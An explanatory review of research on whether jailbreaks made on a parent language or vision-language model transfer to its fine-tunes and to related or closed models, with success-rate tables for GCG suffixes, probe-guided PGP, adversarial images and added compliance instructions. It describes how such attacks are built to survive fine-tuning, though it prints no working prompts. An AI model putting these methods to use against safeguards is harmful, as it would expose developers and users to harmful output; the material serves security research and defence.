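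Attacks that don't use the parent provide another baseline. Translating the requests into other languages succeeded on 23.8% of HarmBench requests to Llama-2-13B's fine-tunes, twice the rate of the inherited suffixes. Translation's success rate was roughly equal to that of the inherited suffixes on Gemma's fine-tunes and within four points of it on those of Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek. Inherited suffixes did clearly better on the fine-tunes of Baichuan2, Qwen2.5, Qwen and Llama-3. An attacker who runs plain GCG on a known parent therefore sometimes does no better than one who knows nothing about the target and translates the request.

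### Attacks that survive fine-tuning more often

GCG is an old method, and its suffixes are unusually fragile. Tan and colleagues ran other attacks on the parents in the same way, so their results can be used to check whether attacks that are stronger on the parent also transfer better to its fine-tuned models. The next table averages the HarmBench results over the eight parents. TUJA and SCAV search using the parent's internal activations as a guide, and PGP is the team's own attack.

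| Attack made on the parent | Success on the parent (%) | Success on both parent and derived model (%) | Share carried over (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54.5 | 23.9 | 44 |
| TUJA | 77.4 | 32.8 | 42 |
| AutoDAN | 62.4 | 39.1 | 63 |
| SCAV | 76.9 | 51.3 | 67 |
| PGP | 95.1 | 73.6 | 77 |

TUJA breaks the parents far more often than GCG does, but the share of its successes that carry over to the fine-tuned models is no larger. SCAV breaks the parents about as often as TUJA, and two-thirds of its successes carry over. An attack's success rate on the parent therefore does not reliably predict how well its prompts carry over. Attacks with a larger margin may still carry over better, because a success rate counts how many prompts work, not the margin by which each one works. AutoDAN's prompts carried over better than GCG's on every parent except Llama-2-7B, seven of the eight. AutoDAN produces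 readable text, so this result fits the idea that attacks that work through meaning depend less on exact weights.

In Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), the researchers test attack prompts on their own fine-tunes of the parent, which stand in for the target, and note which prompts still work. They then train a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise those prompts from the parent's activations, and use it to guide the search for attack prompts. On AdvBench, PGP's transfer rate ranged from 62.6% for fine-tunes of Llama-2-13B to 89.0% for those of DeepSeek. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 87% of requests to the parent and 69.6% of requests to the derived models, so 80% of its successes carried over, compared with 54% for GCG.

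PGP also beat GCG run directly on the derived models, where GCG succeeded on 47.4% of AdvBench requests to the fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B. An attack through the parent can therefore outperform one with direct access to the target, since the quality of the attack matters more than access to the right weights. Querying the derived models and learning from their answers helped relatively little, raising PGP's success rate on the five fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B from 66–78% to 75–85%. PAIR and TAP, which query the target but use no information about its parent, succeeded at most 5% of the time on the same models.

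The classifier that scored these answers is fairly strict, and its instructions exclude vague or very short answers. As a check, two annotators read 50 of the answers it had counted as PGP successes on Llama-2-7B's Alpaca fine-tune. They judged that 37 (74%) contained specific, usable harmful content. The other 13 engaged with the request but were vague, incomplete or obscured by role-play, and none was gibberish. If the same proportion holds for all the answers counted as successes, the 69% success rate for that model means that about 51% of requests got a seriously harmful answer. The check covers only one attack and one derived model, so it doesn't show whether the classifier overcounts GCG's successes to the same degree.

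### Whether a strong attack still needs the right parent

The two versions of the paper differ on this. In the first, PGP prompts made on Llama-2-7B succeeded on 54% to 69% of requests to its five fine-tunes. Prompts made on Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, DeepSeek, Gemma or Qwen succeeded on at most 4% of requests to the same targets. Tan and colleagues concluded that a prompt's ability to keep working after fine-tuning is tied to one parent's lineage, and that an attacker who picks the wrong parent will rarely succeed.

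In the revised version, PGP prompts made on one parent also succeed at high rates on fine-tunes of other parents. The revised attack uses several layers of the parent instead of only the last. The search in the first version could also query the target and stop as soon as a prompt worked on both models, which the revised threat model rules out. Even without this advantage, the new attack does better than the first on Llama-2-7B's fine-tunes.

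If the revised results hold, kinship matters less as attacks get stronger, because stronger attacks tolerate more differences between source and target. That would count against the prediction that further optimisation on the parent makes an attack less useful elsewhere, although PGP optimises for survival as well as for success. However, the change from 4% or less to high rates is large and occurred within one team's work. Until another team repeats the comparison, the size of the kinship advantage for the strongest attacks remains uncertain.

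Attacks can also transfer between models fine-tuned from the same parent. The team ran PGP on each of the five fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B and tried the resulting prompts on the other four. They report moderate success for every pair. An attacker who obtains the weights of one fine-tuned model could therefore use it to attack others from the same parent, even if the parent were unavailable.

### What the probe shows

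PGP is based on the claim that the parent's activations can be used to predict which adversarial prompts will still work after fine-tuning. For Llama-2-7B, a linear probe on the last layer distinguishes prompts that transfer to the Alpaca fine-tune from those that do not with about 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing between balanced classes. Accuracy is generally higher in the deeper layers. In the revised experiments, the probes also predicted transfer to fine-tunes that were not used to label their training data. Whether a prompt transfers therefore depends partly on the prompt and the parent, not just on the fine-tuning.

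The way the first version labelled the prompts makes the result less surprising. Of 250 suffixes made on Llama-2-7B, 88 worked on the parent. For the Alpaca fine-tune, Tan and colleagues labelled 75 as transferable and 175 as untransferable. If the 75 all came from the 88, then 162 of the 175 untransferable suffixes had never worked on the parent. A probe could score well on such data mostly by recognising whether a prompt works on the parent. A sharper test would use only prompts that succeed on the parent and measure how well the probe predicts which of them will fail after fine-tuning.

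A probe can also be accurate without finding anything an attacker can use. The researchers tried four kinds of probe on Llama-2-7B, with accuracies between 75% and 83%. Attacks steered by the linear support vector machine, their usual choice, transferred 69% of the time, and those steered by logistic regression 44%. The two non-linear probes were the most accurate, but attacks steered by them transferred only 2% and 3% of the time. The attack results are better evidence than the probe accuracies that a direction related to survival exists, because they show what happens when the search moves along it.

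The attack results also leave open how much of PGP's success comes from this direction. The search has two aims, to break the parent and to favour prompts likely to survive fine-tuning. Reducing the second aim to a quarter of its best weight lowered the transfer rate on the Alpaca fine-tune from 66% to 56%, still more than twice the rate of plain GCG. Much of PGP's strength may therefore come from breaking the parent more thoroughly, as the margin argument would suggest.

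The survival signal does not seem to depend on the target's fine-tuning task. Against a fine-tune on programming tasks, PGP had a transfer rate of 76% with stand-ins trained on general instructions and mathematics, and 72% when one of the stand-ins had been trained on programming. On the Alpaca fine-tune, the rate was 59% with one stand-in and 67% with three. Ordinary fine-tuning tasks apparently change the parent in similar enough ways, or change its refusals so little, that an attacker can learn what survives without knowing the target's task.

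### Other ways of adapting a parent

Companies also adapt models without full fine-tuning, and Tan and colleagues tested several of these methods. They trained LoRA adapters with about 0.06% as many weights as Llama-2-7B. They report that PGP transferred about as well to these as to full fine-tunes, as one would expect from such a small change.

Preference training is a more demanding test because it can change how a model decides what to refuse. The team continued training its Alpaca fine-tuned models with reinforcement learning, using an existing reward model to score answers and a penalty to keep the models from drifting far from where they had started. The attack remained effective after this step. But the drift penalty limits how far the result generalizes, and preference training aimed at strengthening refusals could give a different one.

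The attack also remained effective after quantisation to 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision, as the margin argument predicts. PGP still worked when the team added a watermark, which biases word choice during generation so that software can later identify the text as machine-written. A watermark does not change the weights, so there was little reason to expect it to make the model refuse again.

The same pattern held for smaller and larger parents. Transfer rates ranged from 58% to 85% for fine-tunes of three models with 1.1 to 3 billion parameters. For Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, they ranged from 52% to 64%, but the team had the resources to train only adapters at that size. They acknowledge that adapters change a model's representations very little and that the attack might not survive a full fine-tune of a 70-billion-parameter model, which they did not test.

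Tan and colleagues also found that PGP's transfer rate stayed largely stable when they varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the Alpaca data for one parent, Llama-2-7B. The rate was 65% when they fine-tuned the same parent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. These tests all used ordinary task data, so they cannot show whether training aimed at refusals would have affected transfer more.

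### Whether fine-tuning had weakened the refusals

If fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, an attack may succeed on it for reasons unrelated to its parent. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's original safety-training data with the data in later fine-tuning tasks. When the model's internal representations of the two datasets were similar, fine-tuning significantly weakened its refusals and made it easier to jailbreak. Low similarity reduced measured harmfulness by up to 10.33%. Two products with the same parent can therefore differ in how well they refuse, even if neither developer intended any change.

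Very little data may be enough to deliberately remove a model's refusals. *Attack via Overfitting* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful question-and-answer pairs made a model comply with a wide range of other harmful requests. Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service can easily spot such pairs, so the paper proposes an attack that uses ten benign examples instead. If a developer's data had a similar effect by accident, attacks from any source would work on the fine-tuned model, and attacks developed on the parent would seem to have transferred.

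Tan and colleagues tested whether the derived models had simply stopped refusing by sending harmful requests, with no attack, to them and their parents. Success was close to zero for all the models, and exactly zero for Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and their fine-tunes, so a complete loss of refusals cannot explain the transfer rates. But the test would not detect a smaller loss. A model may still refuse every plain harmful request, but by a much smaller margin than before, which would make all attacks on it easier.

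The direct attacks better indicate whether fine-tuning reduced the margin. If it had, GCG should have broken the derived models more often than their parents. On HarmBench, the success rates for parents and derived models differ by at most two percentage points for each of the eight parents. On AdvBench, the gap is larger for Llama-2-13B. GCG broke the parent on 24% of requests and its fine-tunes on 29.6%, but with 100 requests that difference could be due to chance.

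The attacks that failed on the parent also suggest that most of the transfer in these experiments comes from inherited vulnerabilities. If fine-tuning had weakened the models, some of those suffixes should have started to work on them, but in the first version of the paper, counting such cases raised GCG's success on the derived models by at most 1.2 points. This conclusion covers only light fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, code and mathematics. A company that trains for longer, or on data close to the parent's safety data, might weaken the refusals enough that attacks from many sources, not only the parent, would work on its model.

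### Weaknesses the parent does not have

Fine-tuning can also create weaknesses that no test of the parent would reveal. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct is a security model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On ordinary examples, it classifies commands in PowerShell, a scripting language common on Windows machines, better than Llama. But it misclassifies some commands that an attacker has rewritten without changing what they do, and Llama classifies those correctly.

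The fine-tuned model's weakness comes partly from its parent, Llama. Interventions on both models' activations show that the classification depends on a route through the later layers that Llama already had. Fine-tuning concentrated this route and made it respond to particular tokens as signs of a suspicious command. This improved accuracy on familiar examples, but a command that does the same job without those tokens can go undetected. The usual test, on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, doesn't reveal the weakness because those examples contain the same tokens.

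The failure here is a misclassification rather than a jailbreak, and the evidence covers one pair of models and one kind of task. Even so, it shows that testing only the parent can miss attacks that work on the fine-tuned model. An attacker who practises only on Llama would have no reason to try the rewritten commands, because Llama catches them. A company that tested Llama thoroughly and then fine-tuned it would also miss them unless it tested again after fine-tuning.

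## Experiments on models that also read images

A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures as well as text, usually has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, each describing a small patch. A projector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the language model's input format. The language model then processes them together with the vectors for the words of the request. Developers seldom train all three parts from scratch. LLaVA, for example, connects CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI, to the chat model Vicuna through a trained projector. Such a model could inherit weaknesses from its encoder, its language model or an existing vision-language model it was built from.

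A picture gives an attacker finer control than a suffix does. An optimiser can change a suffix only by swapping whole tokens, but it can adjust every colour value in an image by a tiny amount. A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens has about $10^{104}$ possible forms. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, with 256 possible values for each of three colours, the number is

$$256^{512\times512\times3}\approx 10^{1{,}900{,}000}.$$

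*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) suggests that image jailbreaks may transfer poorly because an image has so many adjustable values that an optimiser can fit it closely to one model.

### Images that failed on other models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 open vision-language models, 18 of which they built by pairing six chat models with three choices of encoder. Most of the others came from Prismatic, a suite that combines a few encoders and language models in many ways. For each of 30 models, they optimised a single image against that model alone to draw harmful answers to many requests, then tried the image with new requests on that model and on the others. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, scored how harmful and how useful the answers were, so nonsense did not count as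 success.

Every image worked on the model it was made for, usually within 500 optimisation steps. The images had little or no effect on any other model, including those with the same encoder or the same language model. The team then made images against three groups of eight models. Each image broke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one, so eight models may impose too few constraints on an image to force the optimiser towards a weakness that other models share.

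By contrast, Niu and colleagues reported in 2024 that images made on three versions of MiniGPT-4 also jailbroke other models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Niu's team counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success and did not report how often requests succeeded without the attack. When Schaeffer's team sent one of the published example requests to LLaVA with no image, the model gave almost the same harmful answer. Measuring success without the attack matters particularly for these models, because training a language model to work with images can itself weaken its refusals.

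### What "highly similar" meant

The exception in Schaeffer and colleagues' results concerns nine models that they call "highly similar". All nine had the same CLIP encoder, the same 7-billion-parameter Vicuna language model and a projector that started from the same random weights. One was the reference model. Three were trained on the reference model's data plus one or both of two other data sets. Four were later copies of the reference model, saved after 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 passes through its data instead of one. The last had the same ingredients as the reference model but was trained in two stages, first the projector alone and then the projector and language model together.

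An image made on the reference model scored about 87.5% on that model. On the three models trained with extra data, it scored 40% to 60%, compared with about 15% before the attack. It also worked on the later copies of the reference model, but less well the longer they had trained. After three passes through the data, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. These later copies are the study's closest equivalent to fine-tunes of a parent model, and two more passes through the same data removed most of the transfer.

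The adversarial image did not transfer at all to the model trained in two stages. The first stage trained only the projector, so the projector had different weights by the time the language model began to learn. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore suspect that whether an attack transfers depends largely on how image information enters the language model.

In one experiment, an image was optimised against eight of nine "highly similar" models and then tested on the ninth. It worked almost as well as an image optimised directly against the target, except when the target was the model trained in two stages. The paper acknowledges that it has no mathematical definition of "highly similar". An attacker would rarely find eight near-copies of a private product, but one who knows which base model it was built from could make them by altering that model.

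### Images prepared for fine-tuning

In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the eight near-copies with random changes to one model. Their parents were the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba. At every step of the search, they added random noise to the weights of the parent's encoder and projector, so the image had to work on many slightly different versions of the model. As in Tan and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had the parent's weights but could not query the fine-tuned targets.

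The team fine-tuned each parent in four ways, training the language model alone, with the projector, with the encoder, or with both. For the main test they used 3,927 examples that teach a model to reason about safety and refuse harmful requests. These examples are a harder test of inheritance than the ordinary task data in most of Tan and colleagues' experiments.

The robust image came with a text instruction to begin the answer with a set phrase of agreement. An answer counted as a success if it contained that phrase and no stock refusal phrase. The table gives success rates in per cent on 520 harmful requests. The ordinary image is the version whose pixels the optimiser could change without limit.

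| Parts fine-tuned on safety data | 2B: ordinary image | 2B: robust image and instruction | 7B: ordinary image | 7B: robust image and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the parent itself) | 94.8 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Language model | 52.2 | 98.9 | 43.1 | 93.1 |
| Language model and projector | 46.7 | 99.2 | 46.3 | 92.6 |
| Language model and encoder | 0.0 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 89.2 |
| All three | 0.0 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 86.5 |

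In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary image attacks transferred to fine-tuned models only when the encoder stayed frozen. They then succeeded on 24% to 71% of requests, depending on the model and on how far the optimiser could change the pixels. When fine-tuning changed the encoder, every ordinary attack failed on every request. Wang and colleagues' general statement that these attacks rarely transfer to fine-tuned models therefore depends on which part fine-tuning changes. Fine-tuning the projector made little further difference, although Schaeffer and colleagues' two-stage model suggests that projectors matter. These two findings are compatible, because Wang and colleagues' projectors all started from the parent's trained projector and may not have changed much.

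Safety fine-tuning also changed the encoder's weights only slightly. Wang and colleagues divided the typical change in each group of weights by the spread of the parent's weights in that group. This ratio averaged about 1% and reached about 8% at most, well below the 30% random noise used in their attack. Changes of around 1% were enough to stop the ordinary images, but images that had tolerated much larger changes during the search mostly still worked.

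### How much the image contributes

The 86.5% figure overstates how often the model gave harmful help. The instruction tells the model to use the phrase that the scoring program looks for, so a model that opens with the phrase and then says nothing useful still counts as broken. Unlike Tan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues did not report a judge's rating of how harmful the answers were.

The team tested the image and the instruction separately and together. On the 7B model with all three parts fine-tuned for safety, the instruction alone succeeded on 1.9% of requests. Adding an image made without the simulated weight changes left the rate at 1.9%. A robust image without the instruction reached 17.7%, and the two together reached 86.5%. The robust image was therefore essential, but most of the success depended on combining it with the instruction. The team also included the instruction while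 optimising the image, so the comparison cannot separate how much the instruction helped the search from how much it affected the target.

A second score, the non-refusal rate, counts any answer without a refusal phrase, whether or not it contains the phrase of agreement. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B parent's language model on about 205,000 general question-and-answer pairs about images. With no attack, the fine-tuned model's non-refusal rate on harmful requests was 45.4%, up from 0.4% before fine-tuning. Ordinary images made on the parent then produced non-refusal rates of 76% to 91%, but success rates of only 4% to 35%. Much of the apparent transfer to this model may therefore result from weaker refusals.

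The robust attack scored 99.4% on both measures on that model. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that their attack does more than exploit weakened refusals. But an instruction to begin with the phrase would also make the two scores match whenever the model obeyed it. The safety-trained models are better evidence, because the instruction alone achieved little on them.

The clearest evidence that the robust image changed what the fine-tuned model wrote comes from a test without the instruction. The team gave the fully safety-trained 7B model 1,225 text openings chosen to provoke toxic continuations. The toxicity classifier Detoxify flagged 5.4% of the continuations with no attack, 0.9% with an unlimited ordinary image from the parent, and 49.5% with the robust image. The corresponding figures from a second classifier, Google's Perspective API, were 15.1%, 8.2% and 58.2%.

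However, toxicity is a different kind of harm from helping with a dangerous request. Most of the flagged text was obscene or generally toxic, and Detoxify labelled less than 1% as threats. The team had optimised the image to make the parent model produce a set of abusive sentences, so abusive language is the effect one would expect to transfer.

Wang and colleagues report that attack images made on Qwen2-VL had limited success on Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, but they give no success rates. Those later models use a changed image encoder and a different way of combining images with text. The positive results come from one team, which tested two sizes of one parent model and fine-tuned on at most about 205,000 examples, whereas companies may train on millions.

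### One encoder in many models

An image encoder that several developers use unchanged is the closest case to an unmodified software component. BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP all use a version of EVA-CLIP, and LLaVA and many Prismatic models use one version of CLIP. Prismatic training changes the projector and the language model but not the encoder. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested this case directly, and found that jailbreak images did not transfer between models that shared an identical encoder but differed in other parts.

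Studies of other kinds of attack find that the encoder matters more. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) repeated experiments with images that make a model produce a particular text, whatever the user asks. These attacks transferred notably better between models with similar encoders, such as from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP, while transfer between other models varied widely. InstructBLIP is built on BLIP-2, though, so the two share more than an encoder.

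An attacker can also optimise an image to disrupt the encoder's output without using the language model. *VEAttack* (2025) did this with the encoders of two vision-language models, Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2, and tested the images on other models that had to caption 1,000 photographs. The images mostly failed to spoil the captions. The encoders represented the same photographs very differently, which probably explains the failure. The test measured wrong captions rather than jailbreaks, but it suggests that the encoder's particular weights matter even for attacks aimed only at encoders.

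*Multi-Faceted Attack* reports the opposite for jailbreaks. Images optimised for one encoder transferred broadly to unseen vision-language models, which the paper attributes to visual representations the models share. The images were part of a larger attack that also hid the harmful request inside another task, so the overall success rate does not isolate the encoder's contribution.

The rest of the target model can weaken an attack even when the attacker has the model's image encoder. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) compared the parts of a picture that matter most to an encoder alone with those that matter most to a LLaVA model while it writes an answer. They differed, so an attack on the regions that the encoder emphasises may miss those that the language model uses. The evidence is a set of example attention maps, and attention is only a rough guide to what determines an answer.

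The attacker's aim may account for some of the disagreement. An attacker who wants the model to misread a picture can succeed by distorting the encoder's output, and the distortion will carry over to other models that share the encoder. A jailbreak must make a particular language model stop refusing, so it also depends on the projector and the language model. Wang and colleagues' frozen-encoder results fit this explanation, since the language models in those targets also started from the parent's weights.

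### Why suffixes are inherited more easily than ordinary images

Text attacks did transfer between Prismatic models. Gupta and colleagues optimised suffixes on two models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the target, and there was some sign that suffixes worked better on models with the same language model as their source. Sharing an image encoder made little or no difference, which is unsurprising because the inputs contained no images.

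Their distinction between attacks on the input and attacks on internal representations may explain part of the difference. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's vocabulary, so a suffix reaches it unchanged. But if fine-tuning changes the encoder or the projector, the same picture becomes a different set of vectors. Gupta and colleagues gave 100 photographs to separately assembled models and found that no two models represented them similarly just after the projector. By the final layer, models built on the same language model had similar representations.

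This account explains failures between separately assembled models better than failures between a parent and its own fine-tune. Gupta and colleagues' soft prompts also skip the vocabulary, yet they transferred between fine-tunes of one Llama model. The ordinary images in Wang and colleagues' experiments failed after very small changes to the encoder, probably because they had become too dependent on its exact weights. In terms of the margin argument, those changes were enough to use up the images' margin.

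If images depend on their source model because they can vary so freely, restricting them should help them transfer. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) restricted them by transforming and smoothing the image patterns and by aiming for the meaning of an answer instead of its exact words. This attack transferred better than earlier ones, which Cui, Li and colleagues say had overfitted to the source model. Wang and colleagues' results are less consistent. When they fine-tuned only the language model of the 7B parent, a limit on pixel changes raised an ordinary image's success from 43% to as much as 71%. On the 2B model, the same limit lowered it from 52% to 31%.

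Images and suffixes are also hard to compare across studies. About half of Tan and colleagues' working suffixes survived full fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, whereas the ordinary images that failed completely were tested on models newly trained to refuse. After full fine-tuning on general data, an ordinary image with the text instruction still succeeded on 26% of requests, though some of that may come from the weaker refusals this fine-tuning produced. A fair comparison would test suffixes and images from the same vision-language parent on the same fine-tunes, with a judge that reads the whole answer.

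## Tests on published models of known ancestry

Tan and colleagues made their own derived models, so they knew exactly how each one differed from its parent. Researchers who test published models have less control, because the makers of those models chose the training data, the chat format and the amount of safety training. An outsider can only observe which related models share a weakness. But these tests cover models that people actually use, and some relationships that a university team could hardly create itself, such as two large chat models that one company trained separately on much the same data.

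### Suffixes that worked on closed models

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used GCG to look for suffixes that worked on many requests and several models at once. They made two suffixes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and a third on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model, using 25 harmful requests for each suffix. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests to five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

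| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request with an instruction to open with agreement | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two suffixes made on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
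| Success with any of these suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row overstates what an attacker could expect from one suffix, since it counts four tries at each request. PaLM 2 also had more chances to fail than the other models, because the team sampled eight answers from it for each prompt and counted the attack as a success if any was harmful.

Zou and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5's relation to Vicuna might explain why it was so much easier to break than Claude 2. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is in some sense a distilled copy of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image models transfer between distilled models much more often than between independent ones. They proposed testing the conjecture by distilling similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and seeing whether attacks on Claude and GPT-4 then succeeded more often.

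The paper's figures give the conjecture mixed support. The cleanest evidence comes from the suffixes made only on Vicuna, which worked about equally often on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and nearly as often on Google's PaLM 2. GPT-4 answered more of the requests without any suffix, and after subtracting those, GPT-3.5 led by only six percentage points. GPT-3.5 pulled well ahead only when the suffixes were also made on Guanaco or when several were joined together. Adding Guanaco helped most against Claude 1, where success rose from 2.6% to 37.6%, and the conjecture about Vicuna does not explain that gain. Some of Claude's resistance may have come from its chat interface, which seemed to filter requests before they reached the model.

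The team also made suffixes on Llama models that developers had fine-tuned on Claude's outputs. Averaged over a set of closed models, these suffixes transferred better than those from other sources. The conjecture predicts that they would work better on Claude in particular, and the average does not show whether they did.

As the optimiser searched for attacks on the four Vicuna and Guanaco models, the attacks' success on closed models rose at first and then began to fall, as expected if the attacks were overfitting to those four models.

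### A wider range of targets

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested the claim on 13 open chat models. They made 63 suffixes, three from each of 21 source models or groups of models, and measured how much each suffix raised the success rate on 25 requests:

$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max\big(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{without suffix}}\big).$$

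This measure does not count compliance that would have happened without the suffix. The researchers judged the answers with Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, which agreed fairly well with human labels on 256 answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Llama-Guard flags harmful text even if it doesn't answer the request. The researchers used the same 25 requests to make and test the suffixes, which if anything favoured the attacker.

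One set of tests used suffixes optimized on the three groups of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used. Suffixes from some of these groups transferred to MPT-7B-Chat, Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, but the average rise in attack success was close to zero on all six models in the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Two other attack methods, BEAST and AutoDAN, gave similarly uneven results. All six resistant models had received preference training, while the more vulnerable ones had learned to refuse only from example dialogues.

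These results are consistent with Zou and colleagues' figures. When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the earlier experiment with its original settings and phrase-matching, they got similar rates for Guanaco-7B, MPT-7B-Chat and both Vicunas. They also added Llama-2-7B-Chat as a target, and no suffix transferred to it after 500 steps of optimisation, the number Zou and colleagues had used. This suggests that the suffixes in their main experiment did not fail on that model just because the longer runs, about 1,730 steps on average, overfitted to the source.

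The evidence that preference training itself made the difference is weaker. Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one by fine-tuning on examples and one by preference optimisation. GCG broke both equally fast. Meade and colleagues suspect that the model was too small, or that there was too little data, for preference training to work properly. Companies that use preference training also tend to spend more on safety in general, and human attackers had extensively tested several of the resistant models.

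The prompts also differed between models. Meade and colleagues gave the Llama 2 and Starling models Meta's standard system message, a hidden text that includes instructions to be safe and avoid harmful content. They also gave it to OpenChat-3.5-7B, which was the main exception among the models without preference training because suffixes did not transfer to it. The message cannot fully explain the differences in resistance, since Gemma resisted without any system message and several models that Meade and colleagues trained with Meta's message were easy to attack.

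*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* appears to contradict Meade and colleagues by claiming that a GCG suffix is inherently transferable even if the attacker made it on one model for one request. Both could be right, because Meade and colleagues measured what a typical run produces and explicitly left open whether widely transferable suffixes exist. An attacker who can make and test hundreds of suffixes needs only one that works. The typical suffix is more informative for a study of kinship, because a suffix chosen for working everywhere provides little evidence about whether related models are more alike.

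### Same developer, separate weights

Adversarial suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. The two models have separate weights, but Meta trained them on much the same data and gave them the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), chat format and system message. These failures suggest that shared training data is not enough to make attacks transfer.

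The failure to transfer from 13B to 7B is the weaker evidence, because Meade and colleagues had trouble breaking the 13B model at all. The three suffixes optimized on it raised success on it by an average of 4 percentage points. Two of them drew no harmful answers, so the third must have worked on about three of the 25 requests, which left almost nothing to carry over to the 7B model. The failure from 7B to 13B is stronger evidence, because GCG breaks the smaller model more readily, and Lin and colleagues found the same with their own suffixes. Even so, the 13B model's resistance would have hidden a modest amount of transfer.

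Other same-developer pairs gave different results. Zou and colleagues report that suffixes made on Vicuna-7B alone nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models. Those models also have separate weights and much the same training data, but they refuse far less robustly than the Llama 2 chat models. Zou and colleagues also cite two older results from models without safety training. Eric Wallace and colleagues (2019) found that prompts made on a small version of GPT-2 worked on a larger one. Erik Jones and colleagues (2023) reported that about half of a set of short prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic text had the same effect on davinci-002, a later OpenAI model. Models from the same developer can therefore share weaknesses even when their weights differ, though the Llama 2 result suggests that careful safety training can hide or remove much of that shared weakness.

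Published models also allow a comparison, missing from Tan and colleagues' experiments, between chat models that different organisations built on the same base model. Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat were both built on Llama-2-7B, but in Meade and colleagues' tests, suffixes made on Vicuna-7B barely worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Sharing a base model was therefore not enough for transfer when the target had much stronger safety training. Transfer in the other direction is harder to interpret, because a suffix made on a strongly trained model may work on Vicuna only because Vicuna is easy to attack.

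Meade and colleagues also tried to reproduce Llama-2-7B-Chat's robustness by fine-tuning the base Llama-2-7B on conversations with answers written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. The new model refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the models with preference training. But within 100 optimisation steps, GCG had raised its rate of harmful answers by 40 points or more, while the figure for Llama-2-7B-Chat was still zero. The experiment shows that two models with the same base model and similar answers to ordinary requests can differ greatly under attack, but it did not test whether attacks transfer between them.

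### Later replications

Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, repeated the transfer test with a different optimiser and a stricter judge. An answer counted as harmful only if a Llama 3 classifier classified it as harmful and a second model, Beaver-Cost, scored it above a threshold. They tested suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B with 200 requests from four collections. The table gives success rates in per cent, and its last row is for suffixes made directly on the target.

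| Suffixes made on | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Falcon | Mistral | MPT | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | – | 23.0 | 20.5 | 47.0 | 26.5 | 21.0 |
| Vicuna | 16.5 | – | 24.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 20.0 |
| The target itself | 20.5 | 31.5 | 50.5 | 60.0 | 45.5 | – |

The target mattered far more than the source. Mistral was the easiest target for suffixes from either model, and the two sources' success rates differed by at most four points on every target they shared. Vicuna's suffixes had no advantage on GPT-3.5, although Vicuna, unlike Llama 2, had been trained on ChatGPT's output. With 200 requests, either rate could be off by five or six points by chance, which could hide a small advantage. OpenAI may also have changed GPT-3.5 since 2023, because Zou and colleagues told the company about their attack before publishing. Still, the best later evidence does not support the Vicuna conjecture.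 Biswas and colleagues had limited success against the newer GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Claude.

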